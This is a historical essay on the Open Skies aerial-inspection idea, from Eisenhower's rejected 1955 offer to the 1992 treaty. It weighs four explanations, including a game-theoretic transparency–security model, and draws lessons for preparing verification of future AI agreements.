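# Open Skies from its 1955 rejection to the 1992 treaty, and what the delay says about preparing AI verification early

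## What Open Skies was, from proposal to treaty

The name Open Skies refers to both a failed proposal and a treaty signed almost 37 years later. President Dwight Eisenhower made the proposal on 21 July 1955, at a summit of the American, British, French and Soviet leaders in Geneva. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their entire territory. The Soviet leadership refused. On 24 March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the United States, Canada and 22 European states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki. The treaty lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

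### The fear of surprise attack

Nuclear arsenals in 1955 consisted mainly of bombers, which an enemy could destroy on their airfields. A country that attacked without warning might therefore hope to escape retaliation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) gave the American answer to this danger, which was that no sane aggressor would start an atomic war without surprise, so an arrangement that made surprise impossible would also remove the motive for war.

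American officials had specific reasons for alarm, which Pedlow and Welzenbach (1998) describe in *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974*, drawing on the agency's own files. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years before American experts expected one, and a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first American test. Also in 1953, an American military attaché spotted a new long-range jet bomber, later known as the Bison, at an airfield south of Moscow. Early in 1954 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned in a study that a surprise attack might destroy 85 percent of the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the force the United States depended on for retaliation.

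Eisenhower asked his scientific advisers for help that March. A panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported to him in February 1955, five months before Geneva. It found that the United States had no reliable early warning of an attack, according to the editors' notes to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*. The memory of 1941 also influenced Eisenhower, who told reporters in May 1960, "No one wants another Pearl Harbour" (reprinted by Alpha History).

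Soviet fear is harder to measure, because the evidence is largely what Soviet officials and newspapers chose to say in public. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet military newspapers ran stories for months before the summit about the danger of surprise attack in the atomic age. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet government proposed placing observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they would notice if an army began to gather. American critics replied that planes or missiles might strike before any army moved. Soviet diplomats also complained repeatedly about American bases abroad, and in April 1958 they protested at the United Nations that American bombers carrying nuclear weapons were flying across the Arctic towards Soviet territory.

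### An open society and a closed one

The two governments shared the fear, but one had much more information than the other. By 1949 the Soviet Union and its allies had sealed themselves off so thoroughly that the usual espionage methods (agents, travellers' reports, wiretaps, intercepted mail) produced little. The Killian panel described security zones at the borders, thousands of security police and "innumerable informers among the population".

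The remaining intelligence was poor. In August 1953 a CIA official told an Air Force advisory panel that the best available intelligence on the Soviet interior was photographs taken from German aircraft during the Second World War. They were about a decade old and covered nothing east of the Ural mountains. Returning German prisoners and scientists supplied fragments of information. Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, led the intelligence part of Killian's study. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, he later recalled that he and his colleagues would question the generals and admirals in charge and "come away worried" because the officers could not answer.

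Soviet officials faced no comparable obstacle to learning about the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that anyone could hire a private aeroplane and photograph 99 percent of American territory without much risk. The magazine did not explain how it reached that figure, and its claim that the Russians had surely done so already was a guess. The contrast is not in dispute. *Open Skies* (Boulden 1990), a history of the proposal written during the treaty talks, describes the Soviet Union of the 1950s as a very closed society, especially in military matters, and finds that American officials assumed Soviet inspectors would learn little that Moscow did not already know.

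Eisenhower's offer therefore favored the United States, even though it gave each side the same right to fly and photograph. The United States would fill an enormous gap in its knowledge, while the Soviet Union would mostly confirm what it already knew and would lose the protection of secrecy. Much of the later argument about Open Skies depends on this asymmetry. However, the talks never got far enough for American officials to face Soviet cameras over their own bases, and Boulden leaves open whether they would have stayed so relaxed.

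### Why the flights needed consent

A state controls its own airspace, so flying reconnaissance over another country without its permission is illegal, and that country may respond with force. In the late 1940s, US Air Force crews nevertheless looked for gaps in the Soviet radar network and made quick flights inland to take photographs. One crew got 450 miles into Siberia. The Soviet Union at first only protested, but from 1950 its fighters attacked aircraft that came near the border. On 8 April 1950 they shot down a US Navy patrol plane over the Baltic.

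The U-2, a CIA spy plane, was meant to escape such attacks by flying above 70,000 feet. It was under development when Eisenhower spoke at Geneva, and it first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Eisenhower doubted from the start that these flights were wise or proper, and he authorised them reluctantly. After Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, Eisenhower forbade further flights over Soviet territory.

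Boulden points out, however, that any government may agree by treaty to let foreign aircraft photograph its territory, and that no outside power can include a country in such a scheme against its will. Open Skies, in both 1955 and 1992, was an attempt to get states to consent to flights that would otherwise have been trespass.

### The offer and the refusal

The idea reached Eisenhower through Nelson Rockefeller, his special assistant, who had gathered a panel of experts at the Quantico marine base in June. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, was hesitant and did not support it until the evening before the speech. Few people outside the American delegation knew about the proposal in advance. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles reported that it had surprised even the British and the French.

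Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, said that no disarmament agreement was reliable unless inspection covered every part of it. He admitted that American scientists knew of no inspection method that could make certain nuclear weapons had been eliminated. He then proposed to the Soviet delegates the exchange of blueprints and the flights, to begin "very quickly". The offer included no limits on weapons and was meant to protect against surprise attack and serve as a first step towards disarmament.

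Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired that day's session and responded warmly, but over drinks afterward Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party and the more powerful of the two, told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the flights would merely help the two countries' intelligence services confirm their fragmentary information, and that the right way to reduce tension was to reduce arms. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet war hero, that he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true in time of war.

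Eisenhower's memoirs, published in 1963, give a harsher version, in which Khrushchev called the idea a bald espionage plot against the Soviet Union. Bohlen's note, written at the time of the conversation, is probably the better guide to the tone. In it, Khrushchev was polite and said he believed the president was sincere. In both accounts, Khrushchev took the plan to be a way of gathering intelligence.

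### From 1955 to 2002

The refusal did not end the matter at once. The table gives the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 1955 | Eisenhower makes his offer at Geneva; Khrushchev rejects it the same day |
| December 1955 | The UN General Assembly votes 56 to 7 for a resolution that urges negotiators to seek agreement on the plan |
| November 1956 | Bulganin offers to consider aerial photography in part of Europe, up to 800 kilometres on either side of the East–West dividing line |
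| August 1957 | Four Western powers propose inspection zones in Europe, North America, the Soviet Union and the Arctic; Moscow refuses |
| 2 May 1958 | The Soviet Union vetoes an Arctic inspection zone in the UN Security Council; the other ten members vote for it |
| November–December 1958 | Eastern and Western delegations discuss surprise attack at a technical conference, then suspend it and never resume |
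| May 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down the U-2, and a planned four-power summit collapses |
| About 1960 to 1988 | Dormancy: no government presses Open Skies as a separate proposal |
| 12 May 1989 | President George H. W. Bush revives the idea |
| September 1989 | The American and Soviet foreign ministers accept it in principle |
| February–May 1990 | Conferences in Ottawa and Budapest end without a treaty |
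| 24 March 1992 | Twenty-four states sign the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki |
| 1 January 2002 | The treaty enters into force |

Soviet leaders refused every version of aerial inspection that the West put forward in the 1950s, but they also made offers of their own, with conditions that the West would not accept. Accounts of the period often oversimplify this policy. Historians at the Department of State, for instance, describe Khrushchev's refusal as part of an established policy of rejecting international inspection "in any form", which is hard to reconcile with the Soviet proposal for ground observers in May 1955 or with Bulganin's letter of November 1956.

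After the U-2 affair, the Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, repeated an earlier offer to open Canadian territory to Soviet inspection in return for similar rights, but received no answer. Reconnaissance satellites took over much of the work that Eisenhower had intended for aircraft. Governments stopped proposing Open Skies to one another, but aerial inspection continued in other settings, including the Sinai desert, where American aircraft watched the zones between the Egyptian and Israeli armies.

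Bush revived Open Skies in the first foreign policy speech of his presidency, at Texas A&M University. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made openness a slogan of his reforms, and Bush proposed to test it. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Revives Ike’s ‘Open Skies’ Proposal* quotes him as saying that Soviet willingness to embrace the flights "would reveal their commitment to change". He referred to Eisenhower's plan but widened it from two countries to the members of NATO in the West and the Warsaw Pact in the East. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, and Brian Mulroney, the Canadian prime minister, also played a part. Mulroney told Bush before the speech that he supported the idea, and then offered Canadian territory for short-notice flights.

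The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* dismissed the speech as "offers from the past". After the Budapest talks stalled, Boulden judged in 1990 that Open Skies had become a low priority for both superpowers, but states signed the treaty less than two years later.

### Three terms

Verification means checking whether a party keeps the limits it has agreed to. In the INF Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, and each let the other's inspectors visit its sites to check that the missiles were gone.

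A confidence-building measure is an agreed step, such as observation or notification, that reduces the fear of attack without limiting weapons. In 1986, at Stockholm, 35 states agreed to let one another inspect major military activities in Europe from the ground and the air. Large exercises remained legal, but neighbouring states could now check that they were only exercises.

National technical means are a state's own tools for monitoring another state without its cooperation. The main example is the reconnaissance satellite, which photographs a country from above its airspace.

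Eisenhower's offer falls somewhere between verification and confidence-building. He presented it as groundwork for verification, but with no limits in force there was nothing yet to verify except the blueprints themselves. Its immediate use would have been to reassure each side against surprise attack, which is confidence-building. Khrushchev complained, with some justice, that the plan left armaments as they were, since he was being asked to accept inspection now in return for disarmament that might come later. Fitzwater (1992), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Open Skies Treaty*, called the 1992 treaty the most wide-ranging confidence-building regime ever developed, and the American government did not claim that it would disarm anybody.

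### The question the history raises

Bush named Eisenhower's plan when he revived it, so the old proposal was at least remembered, but that does not show whether it helped. Perhaps the work of the 1950s gave the negotiators of 1989 to 1992 a concept they could adopt quickly when politics allowed. Or perhaps the treaty came about almost entirely because of the political change, and diplomats who wanted a gesture of openness would have thought of observation flights without any precedent.

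The difference matters to people who are now designing ways to check agreements on artificial intelligence, such as limits on training powerful systems, before governments have made any. They are in something like the position of the Quantico panel in June 1955, which had an inspection scheme but no two governments willing to adopt it. Did having the idea early help to produce the Treaty on Open Skies, and if it did, what should people designing AI verification do differently?

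## Four explanations of why it failed in 1955 and succeeded in 1992

Whether having the idea early helped depends on why Moscow refused it in 1955 and why 24 states signed a version of it in 1992. If American officials never wanted Moscow to accept, it would have refused a better plan too. Soviet leaders might have accepted a plan that revealed less if they refused because they feared what the cameras would show. Scholars and former officials have proposed four explanations, and each implies something different for people who work on verification before governments ask for it.

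### An instrument of rivalry

Some historians think the Eisenhower administration expected Moscow to refuse and framed the offer so that refusing would hurt the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg, in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, starts from American defence policy, which assumed that in a war the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons, and effectively enough that the Soviet Union could not reply with a massive attack. That required a large lead over the Soviet Union, which the United States had to keep for as long as possible. But Soviet leaders would never sign an agreement that fixed them in second place, so no serious nuclear agreement could satisfy both governments, even though Eisenhower often spoke of ending the arms race. Trachtenberg thinks American officials generally understood this and kept making proposals mainly to avoid offending world opinion.

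Trachtenberg describes Open Skies as one of two very one-sided initiatives. The other was a plan to stop producing the material for nuclear bombs, which would have locked in the American lead. Open Skies was one-sided because the United States knew much less about the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union knew about the United States. Trachtenberg also doubts that the flights would have done much to prevent a surprise attack.

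*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between rivals, points out that either Soviet answer to the Open Skies offer would have served the United States. Acceptance would have yielded information useful for aiming nuclear weapons, and refusal would have made Moscow look stubbornly opposed to peace. The offer therefore reveals little about which answer the United States wanted.

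Kenneth Osgood and James Marquardt place the offer in a longer pattern. In *Form before Substance* (2000), Osgood argues that Eisenhower learned to value psychological warfare while supervising it in the Second World War, and that this commitment influenced his foreign policy as a whole. Osgood's later book, *Total Cold War*, examines how the superpowers used disarmament talks for propaganda. Marquardt claims more broadly that American leaders routinely call for military transparency to discipline rivals and preserve American dominance, and that this increases international tension. His argument could cover 1989 as well as 1955, since Bush also presented the flights as a test for Moscow. The treaty would then have come about because the Soviet Union had become too weak to refuse, and American aims need not have changed.

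Other scholars disagree about Eisenhower's motives. Lindley, in *Cooperative Airborne Monitoring*, notes that W. W. Rostow and the historian John Lewis Gaddis believed Eisenhower was sincere, while Jonathan Tucker called the offer a public relations manoeuvre. Rostow had chaired the Quantico panel, so he was defending a proposal he had helped to start. Trachtenberg recommends a dissertation by Charles Appleby as the best study of the subject, although Appleby takes Eisenhower's arms control policy much more seriously than Trachtenberg does.

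The argument also has a gap, because a government can put pressure on a rival and still hope that the rival will give in. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in 1956 that the United States wanted to bring "maximum moral pressure" on the Russians, and it cited Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for an international pool of atomic material for peaceful use as a precedent. Moscow reacted to that proposal with abuse but agreed after nearly three years of campaigning. An administration that had seen this could reasonably have hoped for the same result with Open Skies.

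If Trachtenberg is right, better technical work in 1955 would have made no difference, because the two governments' aims were incompatible. Someone who prepares a verification scheme early should then worry less about the cameras and more about who presents the scheme and why. A government that proposes a scheme to embarrass its rival may make the rival distrust the idea, and may also lead it to demand more in return for agreeing. The magazine compared the United States to a man who tells the only dealer with a certain sports car that his wife will divorce him unless he gets it, and then finds that the price has gone up.

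### Too much exposure for too little

Another possible explanation is that the Soviet objection was well founded, and Soviet leaders refused because the flights would have exposed them to attack and given them very little in return. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) presents a general theory of this kind.

Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals build expensive weapons when they could in principle negotiate the settlement that an arms race would have led to and save the money. Fear of cheating, the usual answer, cannot be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect. They argue that inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that weaken the inspected state, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn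 how to attack it.

The model has two states, A and B, which dispute something worth 1 in each period. B might arm, and A watches B. In each period, A either acts against B or offers a division of what they dispute. Acting can mean invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own, all of which are costly and end the game. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept, and a refusal also leads to conflict. After accepting, B may invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, A finds out at once. If it fails, A may or may not notice the attempt, and B can try again later.

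Without a deal, B arms, because new weapons would force A to make better offers. A gives B only the minimum that B will accept, and either tolerates the arming or acts to stop it. In a deal, B gives up arming and A gives B more than that minimum. If A catches B cheating, both go back to acting as they would without a deal.

Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so that A has to rely on spies and national technical means. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is possible if and only if

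δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one (less than 1) | 0.9 |
| λ | The chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds | 0.2 |
| τ | The chance that A detects an investment B has made | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| k | The cost to B of one period's investment | 0.05 |
| S | The surplus: what the two states save by having a deal | 1 |
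| G | What B gains from arming successfully, compared with what it gets if A catches and punishes it (the paper writes this as a difference between two values) | 4 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. It is the chance of success times the gain, discounted because the gain comes a period later, minus the cost of the investment. The left-hand side is the deterrent. S is the largest reward A can offer B for good behaviour before A would do better to break the deal itself. B loses this reward if the investment succeeds and everyone learns of it, which has probability λ, or if the investment fails and A detects it, which has probability τ(1−λ).

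The values in the table are invented, but they could describe the following situation. With δ at 0.9, the total the two states can share over time is worth 1/(1−δ), or 10. Suppose that a conflict now would leave A with 6 and B with 3 and destroy the remaining 1, and that A would choose this conflict if there were no deal. A deal then saves 1, so S is 1. Suppose also that new weapons would let B claim 7. G is then 7 minus 3, or 4.

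If A detects one attempt in ten, the deterrent on the left-hand side is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) × 1, or about 0.25. The temptation on the right-hand side is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 4, or 0.67, so the deal fails. If A detects nine in ten, the deterrent rises to 0.83 and the deal holds. The break-even detection rate is about 0.68, so A can miss nearly a third of all attempts and still deter B.

If A cannot see that well without help, B can open up by admitting inspectors, allowing flights or handing over records. The inequality above must still hold, now with the higher value of τ, and with S and G recalculated because A might prefer to punish a cheat by attacking while B is still exposed. A deal with inspection must also meet a separate condition:

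1 + δWᴬ(open) − k + δ[λWᴮ(armed) + (1−λ)Vᴮ(no deal)] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

Here Wᴬ(open) is A's payoff from a conflict that begins while B is open to inspection. Wᴮ(armed) is B's payoff from a conflict after B has armed, and Vᴮ(no deal) is B's expected payoff without a deal. The 1 at the start is the value of the current period.

The condition concerns how each state could leave the deal. A could attack using what its inspectors have learned, and B could shut the inspectors out and start to arm. If these two options together are worth more than everything the states have to share, no division will keep both states in the deal.

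In the example, Wᴮ(armed) is 7, Vᴮ(no deal) is 3, and A would get 6 from a conflict without inspection. Suppose inspection catches nine cheats in ten but also raises what A would get from a conflict to 6.2, at B's expense. The left-hand side is then 9.95, just under the limit of 10, and a deal is still possible. If inspection raises A's figure to 6.5 instead, the left-hand side is 10.22 and no deal is possible, even though inspection is just as good at catching cheats and the first inequality still holds.

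Inspection must therefore be thorough enough to deter B without being so revealing that it tempts A. If it revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. Coe and Vaynman write that the trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods, because they require more intrusive inspection. For example, checking a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs would mean visiting a few large plants, while checking a ban on turning the material into bombs might mean visiting many military bases. The trade-off is also worse for a state with a controlled press and many military secrets, which has more to lose from a visit than an open state does.

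This last point matters for Open Skies because Eisenhower offered the two countries identical rights. In an extension of the model where both states can arm and inspect, Coe and Vaynman find that mutual inspection does not help enough to produce a deal if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

The historical evidence comes from three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but failed to limit air and land forces. Britain resisted the inspections that such limits would have required, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors at his palaces and at the offices of his security service, where they might have learned how to overthrow him. During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964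 but reached a similar agreement, SALT I, after satellites made it possible to count launchers from above.

These cases fit the theory well, and officials did discuss the trade-off in the terms it suggests. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and nobody can measure λ or G for a real state. An analyst might decide that a trade-off was severe just because the negotiations failed. Coe and Vaynman try to avoid this by looking at what officials believed at the time, but there is little record of internal discussion among Soviet officials.

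Coe and Vaynman do not test their argument on Open Skies. They mention Eisenhower's 1955 offer once, in an online appendix listing Soviet positions on inspection, and report only that Moscow rejected it on the grounds that overflights would be used for spying. The same list includes the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which the Soviet Union accepted inspections that posed no threat to its other military capabilities, so Soviet leaders evidently did not object to inspection as such.

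The model fits the 1955 offer only partly, because the offer limited no weapons. There was no cheating to detect and no cost of arming to save, and neither of the model's two inequalities was written for such a case. The model's account of how B behaves without a deal still applies. B stays closed, and Coe and Vaynman stress that it does so to avoid weakening itself in a conflict, not to hide that it is arming, which everyone in the model already knows. By this reasoning, the Soviet Union could be expected to refuse, since the United States was asking for the exposure that normally comes with an arms agreement without offering the agreement.

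However, the model leaves out the benefit that Eisenhower claimed for the flights. It assumes that opening up never improves a state's own prospects in a conflict, and it excludes wars that begin by mistake. A state that frightens its neighbours might be safer if they could see that it was not about to attack. If this benefit was large in 1955, the Soviet refusal is harder to explain by exposure alone.

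For 1992, the explanation is roughly that satellites had already photographed most of what the aircraft would see, so the flights had become much less dangerous to accept. But this doesn't explain why countries wanted the flights. The same satellite coverage would also have made the flights less useful, at least to the two countries that owned the satellites.

Technical preparation can help more under this explanation than under the other three. Designers can look for methods that raise τ without raising Wᴬ(open), as American engineers did for the INF Treaty with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. They can also choose to limit things that inspectors can check without entering sensitive places. McDonnell, who explains the failure of 1955 partly by the proposal's unequal military effects, similarly advises that verification should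 be invasive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so invasive that it becomes intelligence collection.

### Leaders and upheaval

Peter Jones worked on the treaty as a Canadian official and later wrote a history of it. In *Peter Jones's "Open Skies"* (2014), a short essay on the book, he concludes that government agencies will protect their own interests and resist any large change unless the leaders above them insist on it.

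This explanation holds that openness hurts particular agencies, while its benefits, such as calmer relations and reassured allies, go to the country as a whole. A general whose bases appear in the photographs loses secrecy, and an intelligence agency must share pictures it would rather keep to itself. Each agency therefore has reason to object, and together they can block an agreement that would be good for the state. Only someone with authority over all of them can decide that the benefits outweigh the losses. Jones saw this on both sides. The Soviet military put up obstacles to real transparency, and American intelligence officials wanted to use far better sensors than other countries had. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev insisted on a genuine and equal regime, which in his account overcame their agencies' resistance.

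Jones's best evidence is the timing. The talks stalled in 1990, and the Soviet side responded favourably only after the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, when opponents of Open Skies lost their posts. The satellites and the bases that an aircraft might photograph were the same before and after the coup, so if exposure alone had decided the matter, the Soviet answer should not have changed. Jones's account is also somewhat more credible because he says that leaders were decisive, whereas a former official might be expected to exaggerate what officials achieved.

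Coe and Vaynman would reply that domestic quarrels over inspection persist mostly because inspection has dangerous side effects. Hawks and doves disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much harm cheating could do. If inspection had no such side effects, the two governments could end the quarrel by adopting whatever level of inspection satisfied the most suspicious people in either capital. This is a good argument, but their appendix contains evidence for Jones. It describes how Soviet political leaders in the 1980s came to believe that the military opposed inspection largely to hide its disorganisation. In that case inspection threatened certain officers' careers more than it threatened the country, and it took political leaders to recognise the difference.

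The leadership explanation accounts less well for 1955. Eisenhower made the offer himself and Khrushchev turned it down, so there was direction from the top on both sides. Jones attributes the refusal largely to fear that the flights would expose Soviet weakness, which is close to Coe and Vaynman's explanation, and does not say that Soviet agencies forced it on Khrushchev. The leadership explanation also risks circularity if leaders' will is inferred from whether an agreement followed. The coup is valuable evidence because the change of personnel can be observed independently of the treaty.

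If Jones is right, people who prepare early should not expect a good design to create its own demand. They can still find out which offices will object and what those offices are protecting, so a leader who wants an agreement knows where to intervene. They should expect the opportunity to come from events unrelated to their work. A finished plan might then be useful because there would be little time to write one, although Jones's argument does not depend on this.

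### A known idea, ready to use

The simplest of the four explanations is that Bush needed something to propose to Gorbachev in the spring of 1989, and Open Skies was available. The people who suggest this do not present it as a theory, so it has to be pieced together from their accounts.

One of them is John Noble, who ran the arms control bureau in Canada's foreign ministry. In *Canada's Role in German Unification*, Noble (2020) recalls that his staff looked for ideas Canada could give the new president and settled on a revised version of Eisenhower's plan. The most persuasive part of the case comes from Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, who thought the plan was a gimmick and disliked how old it was. By his own account, he lost the argument because he could not think of anything better.

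Leaders often need a proposal before anyone has time to invent one, so they choose from existing ideas that someone nearby can explain in a few minutes. They prefer ideas that will not make them look foolish. People could understand Open Skies from its name, and Eisenhower, a Republican president and war hero, had thought it safe for the United States. Bush considered the idea stale, but he saw little risk in it because Gorbachev would find it hard to reject openness in public.

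Bell and Wier (2019), in *Open Skies Treaty*, describe the treaty as something Eisenhower imagined and Bush built. They connect the two men through their service in the Second World War, which they think taught both of them how much harm a war between great powers does. On this account, the idea was passed down until a president could use it. Bell and Wier were defending the treaty against an American administration that they feared would abandon it, and they may have stressed continuity partly because the treaty's Republican origins would appeal to their intended audience. Noble also had a stake, since he took Scowcroft's defeat as a compliment to his own team.

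A harder problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without Eisenhower's precedent. Flying over a neighbour to check for signs of attack is an easy idea to come up with. Canadian officials who wanted a gesture of openness in 1989 might well have thought of it themselves, and they had to change the old plan considerably to fit two alliances. They may have inherited only a good name. The precedent also doesn't explain the refusal in 1955. This explanation is best read as an addition to one of the other three, which can explain both the failure and the later political opening. It adds a reason why that opening led to observation flights rather than some other measure.

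This is still the most encouraging view for people who prepare early, because it suggests that modest efforts can produce results decades later. A proposal should be simple and easy to remember, and it helps if a respected figure has endorsed it. It also needs people who can find it again, as Noble's bureau did. But being available only gets an idea into a speech. The treaty was signed almost three years after Bush's speech, and judging by Jones's account, getting from the speech to the signing was the hard part.

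### Where the explanations disagree

More than one of the four explanations can be true. A president can make an offer partly to embarrass a rival, and the rival can refuse it because it is dangerous. But the explanations imply different things about the historical record, which can be checked on five questions.

One is what American officials intended in 1955. Trachtenberg's view would be stronger if there were signs that the government was unwilling to carry out the flights even if Moscow agreed, and weaker if officials had made serious plans for Soviet acceptance. Showing that they expected a refusal is not enough, because people sometimes make honest offers with little hope that they will be accepted.

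Another question is whether a different design could have won Soviet agreement. If exposure was the main obstacle, Moscow should have shown more interest in proposals that exposed less, such as inspection zones, or that came with real limits on weapons, than in flights over the whole country. If it treated all these proposals alike, the obstacle was probably the political relationship.

A third question is what survived the dormant years from 1960 to 1988. The case for having an idea ready depends on something having lasted through those years that made a practical difference, such as experience with inspection flights, trained staff or worked-out procedures. If only the phrase "Open Skies" survived, the case is weaker, though the argument Scowcroft lost suggests that even a phrase can matter.

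The exposure explanation doesn't easily explain why the way opened in 1989, because satellites had been photographing both countries for more than two decades by then, and no government revived the proposal in the 1970s. Jones can point to Gorbachev, and those who stress rivalry can point to Soviet weakness. To separate these two explanations, it would help to know whether Soviet negotiators gave way because their leaders had come to want openness or because they had run out of ways to refuse it.

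Assessments differ on whether a treaty that arrived so late was worth having. Marquardt (2005), in *Open Skies Ahead?*, calls its contribution to confidence-building and verification negligible and describes it as an artifact of a bygone era. Bell and Wier think it gave the United States and its allies real security benefits, including pictures that governments could share without revealing secret sources. The answer affects what the history can teach about preparing early, because the problem an idea was meant to solve may have changed by the time the idea is adopted 37 years later.

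## Was the 1955 offer meant to be accepted?

American officials' private discussions are the best evidence of what they intended in July 1955. The State Department has published many of their memoranda and telegrams from the six weeks when the idea went from a panel of outside experts to the president's speech.

### The panel's test

The United States, Britain and France invited the Soviet leaders to Geneva before Washington had decided what to propose there, and Rockefeller gathered the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel to supply ideas. The State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco on Procedures* lists a letter from the panel's chairman, Rostow.

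In Boulden's reconstruction, the panel understood that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in most kinds of military strength but might lose its lead over the next five years. It could try for a serious disarmament agreement or spend heavily to stay ahead, and the choice depended on whether Soviet leaders were serious about disarming. No agreement would be worth much unless each side could find out what the other was doing. The panel therefore proposed to ask Moscow for intrusive inspection and to judge its intentions by the reply. If the Soviet leaders refused, the United States could start a major military spending programme. If they accepted, it would gain the experience it needed to design a system of arms control.

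Boulden drew partly on a book that Rostow published in 1982, so the panel's own chairman is a main source on its purposes. Two critics inside the government left writings that help check that account. In *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, written a week after the panel reported, Taquey (1955) noted that the panel's papers forecast a net Soviet superiority by 1960, especially in technology. He quoted the panel's stated aim of "exacting from the enemy genuine concessions" and complained that the experts offered nothing in return. He thought it beneath the president's office to make proposals "which we know the enemy will reject", and he wanted a list of concessions that the United States could accept.

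Taquey was criticising the whole set of papers, which also covered Germany, trade, travel and the Far East. He mentioned overflights only in passing, as one of several technical subjects that would never "captivate the mind of men". He underestimated the publicity that followed, but his memorandum shows that, more than a month before Geneva, at least one official expected the panel's ideas to fail.

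In *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, the other critic, Lieutenant Colonel Corso (1955), objected to the panel's optimism. His list of "unrealistic" ideas included the panel's view that effective arms control requires trust. "As long as they are Communists, they cannot be trusted," he wrote. Corso would have had little reason to complain if the panel had merely been setting a trap.

### Where the idea came from

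The idea of aerial inspection predated the panel. Max Millikan, who directed a centre for international studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had heard people discuss it at an arms control session in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He proposed it to the panel, which liked it.

Some accounts credit Richard Leghorn, an Air Force reconnaissance specialist, with the idea. Hall's *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (1992) places him on the Beacon Hill Study Group, fifteen experts who met under an MIT project early in 1952 to look for better ways to collect intelligence from the air without Soviet consent. Leghorn's membership shows only that he was working on aerial photography three years before the 1955 offer. It doesn't establish a link between the group and the session Millikan attended, although both belonged to the same small world of Cambridge scientists.

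Harold Stassen's part is easier to document. The State Department's published papers include a progress report that Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, gave the National Security Council on 26 May 1955, two weeks before the panel reported. Dulles wrote in a telegram from Geneva that Stassen and the State and Defense Departments had considered this type of inspection "for some little time". So at least two groups were working on similar ideas that spring, and Rockefeller's was the one that got its version to the president in time for the summit.

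The panel's report, dated 10 June, recommended two agreements. Under the first, the two sides would inspect each other's military installations and weapons, but would not limit arms until they had learned whether such inspection was feasible. The second, a convention, would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes. Officials at control points could inspect and register planes before they crossed a border.

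Eisenhower's proposal six weeks later differed from both agreements. He took inspection from one and overflight from the other, added an exchange of blueprints, and limited the arrangement to two countries. As Boulden quotes the agreements, the one on inspection does not mention aircraft and the flight convention does not mention cameras.

### Rockefeller and Dulles

Rockefeller circulated the report widely but found little immediate support. In July he took the aerial inspection idea to Eisenhower, who was interested. According to Boulden, Dulles was unsure about the proposal and feared that the United States might offer something at the summit for momentary effect and regret it later.

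Dulles was also angry about the way Rockefeller was working. Dulles (1955), in *Memorandum of a Conversation*, recorded a meeting on 12 July at which Rockefeller left him a booklet for the president called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles glanced through it, found that many of its proposals went against State Department policy, and told Rockefeller that the president should not be getting such advice from outside the department. He said that other presidents had relied on private advisers, but that he was not willing to be Secretary of State on those terms. Rockefeller replied that he did not know how else to do his job and would be glad to give it up if it had no real role. He then handed Dulles his own redraft of the president's opening statement for the summit.

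The records from Geneva cast some doubt on historians' common portrayal of Dulles as the last important sceptic. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President* (1955), Dulles told Eisenhower on 16 July that "photographic inspection" seemed to have a great deal of promise. Goodpaster, a military aide, wrote his note on 22 July, the day after the speech, so he may have given the remark more weight than it had at the time. Even so, Dulles's quarrel with Rockefeller seems to have been largely about who advised the president.

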